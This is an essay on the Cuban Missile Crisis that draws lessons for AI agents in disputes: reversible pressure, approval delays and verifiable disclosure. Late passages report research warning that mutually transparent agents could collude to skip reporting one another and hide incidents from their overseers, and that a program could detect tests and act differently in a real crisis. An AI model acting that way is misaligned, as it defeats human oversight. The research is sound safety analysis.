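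The quarantine could still have led to violence at sea. According to the navy's own report, the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, destroyers were instructed to signal a ship to stop, fire across its bow if it sailed on, and then damage a non-vital part of it while trying not to hurt anyone. If the crew put up organised resistance to a boarding party, the navy would destroy the ship. So the quarantine was reversible in its early steps, but not once the navy had destroyed a ship.

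The standard rules also let local commanders decide when to use force, as the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* explains. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, had said on 19 October that he wanted minimum force and no sinkings unless absolutely necessary. From midday on 24 October, only the White House could order a boarding. Commanders could still follow a ship, come alongside and ask what it was carrying.

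### What happened at the line

Dobbs (2008), in *One Minute To Midnight*, plotted the positions of the Soviet ships carrying missiles and found that they did not meet American warships at the quarantine line on 24 October. Moscow had ordered 16 missile-carrying ships to reverse course at about 3 a.m. Washington time on 23 October, 16 hours before Kennedy signed the quarantine proclamation and 31 hours before it took effect. On the morning of 24 October, when the familiar story has the ships turning back at the line, the two closest, the Kimovsk and the Yuri Gagarin, were more than 500 nautical miles from it and heading home. Rusk said that day, "we were eyeball to eyeball, and the other fellow just blinked". Accounts in which the ships begin to turn on 24 October use the date Washington heard about it.

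The news reached Washington slowly. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, received early reports during the night but thought them inconclusive. The navy's plotting room got a similar report at about 9 a.m. and did not pass it to McNamara. The agency told the plotting room at 10:40, after the quarantine had begun, and Kennedy immediately ordered the aircraft carrier Essex, whose group was supposed to intercept the two ships, to leave them alone. The Essex had the order by 11. At 5 p.m. John McCone, the director of the CIA, was still dictating a note about reports that the Kimovsk had turned round when confronted by a navy vessel.

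That afternoon Kennedy's advisers argued about whether to stop any ships. Ball thought the navy should leave the remaining ships alone, since the Soviets seemed to have turned back every ship carrying offensive weapons. Admiral Ricketts, Anderson's deputy, replied that it would be bad to declare a blockade and then intercept no ships, and most of the group came to agree with him.

Kennedy settled on enforcing the quarantine against the ships least likely to cause trouble. The Soviet tanker Bucharest had crossed the line during the night while the navy had lost track of it. The destroyer Gearing found it on the morning of 25 October and hailed it in Russian. The tanker's crew said they carried only petroleum, which was not yet contraband. Photographs showed nothing on deck, and the navy let the tanker continue. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting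 of the Executive Committee*, McCone told ExComm the next day that Havana had celebrated the tanker's arrival.

Kennedy then ordered the navy to board a ship from outside the Soviet bloc first, and several destroyers left their positions to look for one. They settled on the Marucla, a Lebanese freighter, after misreading its name and then receiving a false report that it had turned back. A party boarded it at 7:50 a.m. on 26 October. The cargo included sulphur, asbestos, newsprint, lathes and car parts. The party opened one hold to check an item listed as "electro-measuring instruments" and left after half an hour. The Marucla was the only ship the navy boarded on the quarantine line.

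### Whether Kennedy moved the line

Another popular story is that Kennedy bought time by moving the quarantine line closer to Cuba. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, the navy proposed stopping ships 800 miles out, beyond the reach of Soviet fighters, and Kennedy ordered the line moved closer at the British ambassador's suggestion. Robert Kennedy's memoir gives a similar account. Allison went further in *Essence of Decision*, arguing that the navy did not carry out the order.

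The naval record fits neither version. On 24 October the navy assigned 12 destroyers to an arc around Cape Maisi, the eastern tip of Cuba. The coordinates in the navy's report put all 12 stations between about 500 and 515 nautical miles from the cape. The fleet's order of 21 October had already set the distance at 500, two days before Kennedy's supposed intervention, and the navy did not move the line inward until 30 October. Most likely Kennedy asked McNamara on 23 October to put off the first boardings, and the two agreed not to stop Soviet ships before the ships reached the line. That would have given Khrushchev extra hours without moving the destroyers. He did not need them, because his ships had already turned back that morning.

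### What the time bought and what it cost

The main argument for the quarantine is that it left the next move to Khrushchev. He had to choose between sending his ships towards a line of destroyers and holding them back, and he held them back within about eight hours of Kennedy's speech. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for McNamara, November 13* reports that 16 bloc ships reversed course and that none with a suspicious cargo tried to get through. After an air strike, he would instead have had to decide how to respond to the deaths of Soviet soldiers.

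The quarantine also made mistakes less damaging. On the morning of 24 October the White House was wrong about where the Soviet ships were, and a radio message was enough to stop the Essex from acting on the error. No radio message could have undone an air strike. Kennedy could also ease the pressure without giving it up. The Navy Department Library notes that he suspended active quarantine operations on 30 October while the UN tried to arrange inspections. The destroyers stayed in position to resume the quarantine.

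The main argument against the quarantine is that it did nothing about the weapons already in Cuba. Dobbs found that the Aleksandrovsk, with nuclear warheads on board, reached a Cuban port at dawn on 23 October, before the quarantine line was in place. Work on the missile sites continued, and on 26 October Kennedy authorised a public statement saying so, according to the Navy Department Library. The longer Kennedy waited, the more missiles would be ready to fire if he had to attack.

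Kennedy had set no deadline, so Khrushchev could wait. Kennedy had seen this problem on 22 October, and by the 25th Bundy was warning that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". Dixit and colleagues think that the gentle enforcement of the quarantine also encouraged Khrushchev to ask for more. He saw the navy wave civilian ships through and give the Marucla a cursory look, and then he also demanded the removal of the Jupiter missiles. He might have done so anyway, since the Presidium had already agreed to look for a better deal.

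Meanwhile the pressure to attack was growing. On 25 October, as the UN secretary-general was appealing for a standstill, McNamara and Gilpatric urgently asked for ways to tighten the quarantine. Two officers spent three hours drawing up a list, which the National Security Archive has published. The navy could ban more goods, stop ships a few miles off Cuba, or forbid submarines from travelling underwater near a line that several Soviet submarines were already approaching. Two days later the Joint Chiefs proposed air strikes and an invasion.

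The quarantine was probably worth the risk, mainly because both governments used the delay to work toward a settlement. The Presidium backed a trade on the third day after Kennedy's speech, and Kennedy made his offer on the fifth. If neither had sought one, the quarantine would have postponed an air strike by about a week, and the strike would have had more working missiles to destroy.

### Which hostile steps an AI agent can take back

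An AI agent can use reversible pressure only if it knows which of its moves are reversible. The dispute between the software supplier and the hospital group includes both reversible and irreversible moves. In the table, escrow means that a neutral third party holds the money until the dispute is over.

| Step | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend access to the software | Restore the accounts | Work lost and appointments missed in the meantime |
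| Pay the disputed sum into escrow | Release the money | Interest, and perhaps a shortage of cash |
| Delete the customer's records | Restore a backup, if there is one | Everything since the last backup, or everything |
| Publish confidential files | Impossible | Whoever copied them keeps them |

An agent can sometimes make an irreversible step reversible. For example, the supplier can turn a deletion into a long suspension by keeping the hospital group's records in a locked archive for 30 days. Publication can't be made reversible this way. A suspension can also become irreversible if it lasts too long. After two weeks without records, the hospital group will have moved to a competitor, and some patients may have suffered harm that restoring the account can't repair.

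The other side also has to be able to tell that the pressure is reversible. In 1962 anyone could see that the destroyers were standing still. If the hospital group's agent sees only that its records have vanished, it has to consider that they may be gone for good, and it may retaliate accordingly. The supplier's agent can avoid this by leaving a read-only copy visible.

### What a delay buys agents that act in seconds

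ExComm had most of a week to choose a response. If Kennedy had needed an answer on the first day, he would probably have ordered an air strike. Two AI agents could escalate through a suspension, a stopped payment, a cancelled contract and a leak in under a minute. In a wargame that RAND, a US research organisation, published in 2020, the speed of the players' autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

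Financial exchanges have sometimes paused trading by fast computer programs. On 6 May 2010, US share-index futures were falling steeply and automated traders were selling to one another. A safety mechanism at the exchange halted trading in the main contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices soon began to recover.

Extra time helps an AI agent only if something new arrives during it, such as a decision from the principal, the result of a check, or evidence that somebody made a mistake. An agent that runs the same model on the same information will probably reach the same conclusion an hour later.

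Take the two coastal states with unmanned patrol boats. One state's agent sees the other's boat enter its waters and is 95% sure that this was deliberate. If so, disabling the boat is worth 1 million dollars. If the boat has only lost its navigation signal, disabling it starts a fight that costs 10 million. Acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 million on average, so if the only alternative is to do nothing, the agent attacks. Now suppose it can follow the boat for ten minutes at a cost of 0.1 million, and that half of all such faults come to light in that time. Waiting is then worth 0.95 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.6 million. In general, if the agent is right with probability *p*, a mistake costs *L*, the delay costs *d*, and a share *s* of mistakes comes to light during the delay, waiting is better when

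$$d < s(1-p)L$$

The value of *s* depends on who has time to check. Ten minutes may be enough for a duty officer to telephone the other navy, but in ten seconds only another program can check anything. The cost *d* depends on what the other side does meanwhile. In Cuba it rose every day as the crews finished more launchers. If the other state's boat could lay mines during the ten minutes, costing the first state another 0.3 million, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. If an agent always waits an hour, an opponent who knows this can do what it wants before the hour is up.

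A delay therefore makes most sense for steps the agent cannot undo, as long as it can respond immediately with steps it can undo. The navy worked in roughly this way from 24 October. Captains could follow and question ships on their own authority but needed Washington's approval to board. Kennedy's order to hold back reached the Essex within about 20 minutes. Similarly, the supplier could let its agent suspend and restore access in seconds but make it wait a day and get a named manager's consent before it deletes or publishes anything.

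Requiring approval only for irreversible actions also keeps the manager's workload manageable. If the agent takes 500 actions an hour and one in a hundred is irreversible, the manager has to decide on five an hour. A manager who had to approve all 500 would soon be approving them without reading them.

The manager may still let the day go by without deciding, and then the delay turns into Bundy's plateau. A deadline would help, although it may also change how a language model bargains. The harder problem is that the hospital group's agent may have no such rule and could publish the supplier's files while the supplier's agent waits for consent. Both firms would have to adopt the delay, and each would have to trust the other's software to follow it. They would need less trust if they gave a third party the disputed money and a backup of the records before any quarrel started, so that neither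 agent could destroy or keep them on its own. No such arrangement could protect files that both sides already hold.

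## What each side did not know about the other's forces

During the quarantine, American pilots flying low over Cuba photographed a launcher for a short-range rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead. They never found the warheads, and the Pentagon kept planning an invasion without knowing whether any were in Cuba.

Private information can concern capability, meaning what a side's forces can do, or resolve. Photographs can sometimes reveal capability, but resolve is harder to observe, and on 27 October Khrushchev did not know Kennedy's. That evening, according to Thomas Blanton in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, Kennedy had Rusk approach Andrew Cordier, a former UN official then at Columbia University. If the talks with the Soviet ambassador failed, Cordier was to urge the UN secretary-general to propose publicly that both sides give up their missiles in Cuba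 and Turkey, which Kennedy could then accept. Khrushchev settled for less the next morning. Had he known of this, he would have had a reason to wait for the public trade. Only Kennedy and Rusk knew of the plan until Rusk described it in a letter in 1987.

The Americans had misjudged Soviet resolve too. In a joint estimate on 19 September, the US intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow was unlikely to do anything as provocative as putting offensive missiles in Cuba. But McCone thought the new anti-aircraft missiles on the island might be there to protect something more important, according to Coleman (2007) in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, a history of the short-range weapons.

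### The short-range nuclear weapons

On 7 September Khrushchev added warheads for two kinds of tactical nuclear weapon to the shipment. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in this case against an American landing. The table gives Coleman's figures. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.

| Weapon | Range | Nuclear warheads | Force of each | What US analysts made of it |
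|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, an unguided rocket that the Americans called the Frog | Up to 40 km | 12 | About 2 kilotons | They photographed launchers but no warheads |
| FKR, a cruise missile | 145–175 km | 80 | 5–12 kilotons | They took it for a coastal defence missile with an ordinary warhead |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* counts 158 Soviet nuclear warheads of all types in Cuba by the time of the blockade. *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris 2012) lists 60 for the longer-range missiles. That leaves 98, of which 92 were for the Lunas and FKRs and six were probably bombs for the IL-28 aircraft.

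Refugees had reported the Lunas by 19 October, but analysts did not find them in high-altitude photographs. Low-level flights began on 23 October, and on 25 October one photographed a launcher at a camp near Remedios, in central Cuba. Kennedy heard about it the next day. The warheads were much harder to find because they were small and Soviet soldiers guarded them in bunkers or caves. Analysts counted the cruise missiles fairly accurately, at 150, but did not notice there were two types. According to the National Security Archive, some of the nuclear ones were 15 miles from the US naval base at Guantánamo.

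The Americans also undercounted the Soviet troops in Cuba, who numbered more than 42,000. The administration announced that their number had peaked at about 17,000, and analysts later raised the figure to 22,000. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion, even without a nuclear explosion. That estimate was probably too low, because planners thought the garrison was about half its real size.

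### Who could order their use

American policymakers did not learn that the warheads had been there until January 1992, at a conference of former officials in Havana. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped organise the deployment, mentioned them as if everyone knew. McNamara interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly.

Gribkov also seemed to claim that Khrushchev had authorised General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, to fire the nuclear weapons there if the Americans invaded. The claim alarmed people even more, but historians soon disputed it. Mark Kramer, who studied the Soviet chain of command, wrote that commanders were "categorically forbidden" to use the weapons without explicit orders from Moscow. The Soviet defence ministry had drafted an order authorising Pliev to use them, but nobody signed or sent it. Notes of the Presidium's meetings support Kramer.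 They show that Khrushchev responded to Kennedy's speech by instructing his commanders not to use nuclear weapons without direct orders.

But Gribkov was right about the weapons. Deployment plans that came to light later listed even more of them than he had described. People kept repeating the claim about Pliev's authority after it was corrected, including Arthur Schlesinger, a former adviser to Kennedy, who was still doing so in 2006.

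Despite the ban, Pliev's troops had the technical means to fire the weapons, and in an invasion he might have had to choose between using them and losing them. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes a Soviet officer named Beloborodov, who thought that using the weapons "would be the beginning of the end".

### Why the warheads deterred nobody

Khrushchev had sent these weapons to protect Cuba from invasion, but they could not deter American leaders who did not know about them. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion of the island, which held 92 warheads for use against an invading force.

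The seabed example shows how secrecy can hurt both sides. A expects 40 from a fight. Suppose B has a hidden weapon that would raise A's losses in a fight from 20 to 50, so that fighting is really worth only 10 to A. If B offers 30, A refuses because it still expects 40. They fight, and on average A gets 10 and B gets 30. If A had known about the weapon, it would have accepted the 30 and B would have kept 70.

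The Americans learned a little about the weapons in Cuba, which led them to prepare for a nuclear battle but not to give up their plans to invade. After the photograph of the Luna launcher, Admiral Robert Dennison, who would have commanded the invasion, asked for tactical nuclear weapons. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs let him take launchers that could fire nuclear rounds, but no warheads without the chiefs' explicit approval. On 2 November General Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plans were adequate as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. If the Cubans used them, he wrote, American forces would respond at once with overwhelming nuclear force against military targets.

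### If Khrushchev had announced them

Would a settlement have been easier if Khrushchev had announced on 25 October, after the Presidium had backed a trade, that his troops in Cuba had about 90 battlefield nuclear weapons for use against a landing?

An announcement that there were nuclear warheads for the Lunas in Cuba would have given Kennedy a strong argument against the Joint Chiefs. McNamara said after the Havana conference that ExComm might have given different advice if it had known about the warheads. Coleman thinks such claims exaggerate the surprise. He found that officials discussed the Lunas, in private and in public, and assumed that warheads might be there. But most of that discussion took place in November or later. There is no record that ExComm discussed what the Lunas meant between the briefing on 26 October and Khrushchev's retreat two days later, so an announcement would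 have told Kennedy something he was not thinking about.

Telling Kennedy about the weapons could also have made the crisis worse. Dennison would have had a much better case for nuclear warheads, and the air force would have had a reason to strike before Soviet crews could move the weapons. Kennedy might not have believed Khrushchev either, since Soviet officials had spent weeks denying that there were offensive missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev could have proved the claim only by showing where the weapons were, which would have exposed them to American bombing.

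The terms would have been harder to settle as well. On 7 November ExComm decided not to demand the removal of the Lunas. McNamara argued that they were not offensive weapons in the administration's sense, and Bundy feared that Khrushchev would feel pressured by yet another demand. Kennedy preferred to leave them there rather than give a formal guarantee not to invade in exchange for their removal. After a public announcement of 90 nuclear warheads, he could hardly have left the warheads off the list of weapons to be removed. He would have needed to check that they were gone, and Castro would not admit inspectors. US ships could count large missiles on the decks of freighters, but they could not have counted warheads hidden in a cave. The former State Department official Raymond Garthoff argued that doubts about whether any remained would have seriously troubled the settlement. Even without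 such an announcement, rumours of long-range missiles hidden in Cuban caves worried Kennedy for months, and he could not disprove them.

So an announcement would probably have made an invasion less likely and a settlement harder to complete. A private message to Kennedy would have had fewer drawbacks, because voters and senators would not have known what to demand, but it would have been no easier to believe. Kennedy did not invade, and the secret did less damage than it might have. It would have done the most damage if the talks had failed.

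### Whether AI agents could prove what they have

Khrushchev could not prove one fact without giving away another. A cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, can help software agents with part of this problem. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines it as a scheme in which the sender first transmits a string that fixes a message without revealing it, and later releases a key that reveals the message. In the dispute over the fishing ground, one state's agent could commit on Monday to a list of its patrol boats and open a single entry on Thursday. The other side would know that the entry had not changed since Monday. To know whether the entry was true on Monday, it would need an inspector or a sensor that both sides trusted.

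If each side can prove its strength, each may end up knowing the other's. Suppose a navy has 10, 20 or 30 boats and can prove how many. A navy with 30 will do so. Silence then means 10 or 20, so a navy with 20 will also prove its number, and a navy that stays silent must have 10. Economists call this unravelling. The navy with 10 boats would be better off if nobody could prove anything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reports a similar result for a broad class of disclosure games. In some equilibria, a side that can show evidence may do worse than if it had none to show.

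*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which unravelling fails. Country 1 offers Country 2 a division of some territory, and they go to war if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, which Country 1 could attack by surprise. Suppose Country 1 would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. If both places are equally likely, it would lose 2.5 on average, so it does not attack. But inspectors who came to measure the army would also find the weak point, and Country 1 could then attack it and be certain of gaining 10. A strong Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, it offers less than a strong Country 2 will accept, and they go to war.

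### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each side reveal its information only to an opponent that has already bound itself not to misuse it.

1. There is a planned settlement for every possible set of facts. For example, Country 2 gets 40% of the territory if its army is weak and 55% if it is strong, and nobody attacks the weak point in either case.
2. Each country submits a program. The program decides whether to reveal the country's private information and what the country does afterwards, and both decisions can depend on the other country's program.
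3. If Country 1's program is the one the plan calls for, Country 2's program reveals the strength of its army and its weak point.
4. Both programs then carry out the settlement that fits those facts.
5. If Country 1 has submitted any other program, Country 2's program reveals nothing and takes the action that leaves Country 1 worst off.

Country 1 might want to learn the weak point and then attack it, but a program that would do this is not the one in the plan, and so never learns the weak point. This means nobody has to rely on Country 1's good faith after the disclosure.

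The result is a theorem about which settlements can hold. Let $t_j$ be what side $j$ privately knows, $x_j(t_j)$ what it expects from the settlement, and $\tau$ the punishment that the other side would use. A settlement that the sides can actually carry out is an equilibrium if, for every $j$ and every $t_j$,

$$x_j(t_j) \ge \max_{a_j} \mathbb{E}\left[u_j(t, a_j, \tau)\right]$$

Here $u_j$ is side $j$'s payoff, $a_j$ is any action it could take, and the average is over the facts it does not know. In words, each side must expect at least as much from the settlement as from its best response to the punishment. Only settlements that meet this condition can be equilibria. Some equilibrium settlements waste nothing, and bargainers with private information often cannot reach such settlements by other means.

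The first version of the scheme is brittle, because a program that behaves identically but has one line written differently counts as a cheat. Two navies with different contractors would fail this test at once. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a second version, in which each program runs the other to see whether it would disclose and cooperate. Two programs that run each other could go on for ever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes them stop together. This opens a small gap for cheats. If *u* is the largest payoff available in the game, a cheat can gain at most

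$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

With ε at 1%, that is about 2% of *u*. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the programs also need direct access to the probabilities with which the others choose their actions, and watching one action does not reveal those.

Reading the other side's code may expose its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a secure box as one remedy. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, and the copies read each other in full but report only what the programs would reveal and do. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. The countries would still have to show that the agents they deploy are the ones they put in the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no present institution or AI system is transparent enough for the scheme. They also doubt that agents from different developers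 could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of whether agents can cooperate with less information about each other. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One program in the paper cooperates only if it finds a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, and nobody can exploit it. The paper also tests programs with only partial information about their opponents, as when an agent knows just that the other comes from the same company. In its experiments, the more the programs could see, the more cooperation was stable and the more often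 it emerged when successful programs spread.

Duclaux and colleagues consider this dangerous. Many schemes for supervising AI systems depend on agents checking and reporting one another, and agents that can see into each other may agree not to do so. The patrol boats' agents might use the same openness both to avoid a fight and to hide their near-collisions from the two navies.

### What disclosure cannot do

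Some advantages disappear once the other side knows about them. Suppose one state's agent has found a flaw in the other's radar software that lets it blind the radar. If the agent describes the flaw to prove it has this advantage, the other navy will quickly repair the software. A program could be designed to keep the information secret, but that wouldn't help once an engineer had seen the flaw. A secure box might work better if it held a copy of the radar software, let the agent attack it, and reported only whether the attack worked. But a successful attack would still alert the other navy that there was a flaw to look for.

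An agent can also mislead by choosing which proofs to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who commits to one public test but can then run more tests privately and publish only some of the results. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many tests the sender can run, and favourable extra results could help the sender, the sender loses the full benefit of the public test. This is a particular problem with software, which can run a thousand private tests overnight. A navy whose boats intercept a target half the time could publish twenty successes and leave out the failures, and a rival who knew this would discount all twenty.

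Resolve is harder to prove than any of this, because boats in a harbour can be counted now, while resolve is what a side will do in a situation that has not happened yet. If an agent is a fixed program, the other side can run a copy in a simulated crisis and see what it does. But a program that can detect a test may give way there and hold out in a real crisis, or the reverse. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore hide from their programs how deep in a simulation they are. A test of a language model would have to resemble a real crisis so closely that the model could not detect the difference.

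The resolve that matters may also be a minister's rather than the agent's, since a minister can replace the agent's instructions overnight and nobody can run a copy of the minister. Kennedy prepared the approach through Cordier on 27 October without having to decide whether to use it, so Khrushchev could not have learned from even a complete record of that night's discussions what Kennedy would do on the 29th. A government could lock its agent's instructions, but it would then give up the ability to switch the agent off.

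## Fear of losing control of one's own forces

On 27 October Kennedy and Khrushchev could not be sure they controlled their own forces. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without asking Moscow, an American pilot flew into Soviet airspace by mistake, and the captain of a Soviet submarine called for his nuclear torpedo. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The historian Serhii Plokhy writes in a 2021 magazine article, *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, that Khrushchev did so because he was alarmed to learn that his troops had fired without orders.

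A leader loses control when his forces do something that he did not order and would have forbidden, even if he never hears about it. He fears losing control when he thinks this may happen, even if it never does. He pretends to have lost control when he tells his opponent that he cannot hold his forces back, in order to frighten him. Pretending only imitates brinkmanship, which Dixit and colleagues call "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". Of the three, only fear could have given either leader his own reason to hurry towards a settlement, and the best evidence of it is what he said and ordered where the other side could not hear.

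### The two U-2s

At 18:20 Moscow time on 27 October, 11:20 a.m. in Washington, two anti-aircraft missiles shot down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2, which had been over Cuba for an hour and twenty minutes. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, explains how this happened. General Pliev, the Soviet commander, had told his troops not to fire without his explicit confirmation. But he had fallen ill and his deputies could not reach him, so they made the decision themselves. They had spent a sleepless night expecting an invasion, and they had learned in training that bombers usually follow reconnaissance planes.

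Khrushchev had a written report by the next morning. In a note timed at 10:45, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, named the regiment that had fired and wrote that its purpose was to stop the Americans from getting their photographs (*Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, 1962). He did not say who had given the order. In a telegram at 16:00, he complained that Pliev had been "too hasty" while an agreement was emerging, and told him to start dismantling the missiles (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962, which uses code names for both men). Moscow had already forbidden Pliev to use the anti-aircraft missiles. At 18:30, in a third message, translated by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Malinovsky forbade him to send up fighters as well.

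Kennedy knew about the shooting by that evening. Many of his advisers took it as a deliberate escalation that cancelled Khrushchev's offer to negotiate, and his military advisers urged him to bomb at least the site that had fired. He refused, although he too assumed the order had come from the Kremlin.

The other U-2 had left Alaska for the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, lost his way and crossed into Chukotka, in the far north-east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went to bring him home, but nobody fired. "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said of the incident. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Washington was afraid that Moscow would see the flight as the last preparation for an attack.

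Glaeser thinks this blames the wrong thing. The air force had scheduled the routine flight before the crisis, and the crisis made it dangerous. Daniel Ellsberg has suggested that air force officers left the flight in place to provoke a war, but this is speculation. The day after the flight, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet side could have mistaken the plane for the start of a bombing raid.

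### Submarine B-59

On the evening of 27 October, American warships were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface in the Sargasso Sea. It was one of four diesel submarines that Moscow had sent towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. B-59's torpedo had a 10-kiloton warhead. An extract from Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), posted on Marginal Revolution, describes the American crews nearby as moments away from death or shipwreck.

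McNamara had forbidden the navy to use live ammunition against Soviet vessels, so the destroyers signaled submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges, which are weaker than real ones. The Americans had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal a few days earlier, but Glaeser thinks it highly unlikely that the submarine captains ever received it.

There are two main versions of what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team on board, gives one in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He recalls that the batteries were nearly flat, the temperature was 45–50°C, and officers were fainting. After about four hours of explosions, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, decided that war might already have begun. He told the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to get it ready. He then talked to Vasily Arkhipov, the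 chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and to the political officer, and decided to surface instead. In Orlov's version, the danger had passed before B-59 surfaced.

Plokhy's article places the danger later, when B-59 was on the surface recharging its batteries, surrounded by American ships. A plane dropped flares to take photographs, and Savitsky thought he was under attack. He went below and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but a signals officer's searchlight had stuck in the hatch. The delay gave Arkhipov, who was still on the bridge, time to see the Americans signalling an apology, and he called off the order. Both versions may be true. The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, a review of Plokhy's book, reports that in the full account Savitsky wanted to fire on two occasions, once under water and again on the surface.

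The evidence for the surface version is weaker than its detail suggests. In his only known public statement, made at a conference in 1997 and translated by the National Security Archive (2022), Arkhipov described planes passing 20–30 metres above the bridge and firing more than 300 shells, and a captain too dazzled to understand what was happening. He said the captain *could* have dived and then treated the firing as an attack. He did not describe his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only in quoting a newspaper headline. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade and was not there, said in 2012 that Savitsky had given the order on the surface but that it never reached the torpedo officer.

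The popular story that three officers voted on whether to fire is also doubtful. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that Plokhy does not confirm it. Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo at least once, but nobody can say how close he came to firing it.

Kennedy had discussed with his advisers how the navy would signal to submarines, but the Americans did not know that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo ready or nearly ready. Khrushchev does not seem to have known either. The submarine commanders drafted a report for Moscow in December 1962 that did not mention any incident on B-59, and they tried to keep the story quiet for almost 40 years.

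In a similar story, a few hours later, an American missile crew on Okinawa is said to have received an order to launch. Their commander questioned it because the alert level was too low for a launch, and his superiors withdrew it. Researchers have found no document that confirms this.

### Castro's letter

Khrushchev also had to worry about his ally Castro, who wrote to him during the night of 26–27 October that an American attack was almost certain within 24 to 72 hours. Castro wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must not give them the chance to launch the first nuclear strike, and that the invasion would be the moment to remove that danger for ever.

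Castro had no authority over the Soviet missiles, but his anti-aircraft crews fired at low-flying American planes on 27 October.

Three days later, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný about Castro's letter, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). He said that Castro had warned of an attack within 24 hours and had proposed that the Soviet Union start a nuclear war, which left his colleagues "completely aghast". Khrushchev had shortened Castro's deadline and left out his condition that the Americans invade first. In *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, he recalled that when he and Castro later met in the Soviet Union, he accused Castro of suggesting a nuclear strike, and Castro denied it. Castro had asked for a strike, but only in response to an invasion, so each man was partly right.

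### Did the fear produce the settlement?

Fear of losing control of their own forces could have driven the settlement only if the leaders knew about the incidents in time, were afraid because of them, and changed their terms or timing as a result. The table shows what each leader knew by the time Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

| Incident | Kennedy | Khrushchev |
|---|---|---|
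| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Knew, but thought Moscow had ordered it | Knew |
| U-2 over Soviet territory | Knew, and knew it was a mistake | Knew, but not whether it was a mistake |
| Castro's letter | Did not know | Knew |
| Submarine B-59 | Did not know | Almost certainly did not know |
| Supposed launch order on Okinawa | No sign that he knew | No sign that he knew |

B-59 therefore shows how dangerous the crisis was, but it can't help explain why it ended. The American Scholar contrasts two recent historians, Theodore Voorhees, who thinks there was never much danger of nuclear war because both leaders had matters under control, and Martin Sherwin, who thinks the world escaped by luck. The submarine is strong evidence for Sherwin's view. But a leader can only fear what he has some inkling of, and on 27 October both leaders were probably less afraid than they should have been.

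Kennedy's remark about the lost pilot suggests that the incidents he did know about made him afraid. His brother's talk with the Soviet ambassador that night is harder to interpret. Dobrynin (1962), in *Dobrynin’s Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, reported that Robert Kennedy began with the plane shot down over Cuba. He said the military wanted the president to let American planes return fire, which would start "a chain reaction" that would be hard to stop. He mentioned, as if in passing, that some of the generals were "itching for a fight". He asked for an answer the next day but insisted that this was a request and not an ultimatum.

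Robert Kennedy was exaggerating a real fear. Advisers were pressing for a strike, and Dobrynin had never seen him so upset. But it was also useful to frighten Khrushchev, and he said that the government would have to return fire even though the president had just refused to bomb the site. Most of what he described was a chain reaction in which each government orders its next step because it feels it has no choice, rather than forces disobeying orders.

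Khrushchev stressed that he controlled his forces rather than pretending to have lost control. He told Novotný that he had written to Kennedy that the missiles were in the hands of Soviet officers, who would not fire without orders from their government. This was true of the nuclear missiles, but his officers in Cuba fired the anti-aircraft missiles without such orders. Malinovsky's messages to Pliev show that Moscow did not want this to happen again. Khrushchev did not admit to Novotný that the officers had acted without orders. He presented the shooting down of the U-2 as a success, saying that the Americans had flown over Cuba, "but we have shot down one".

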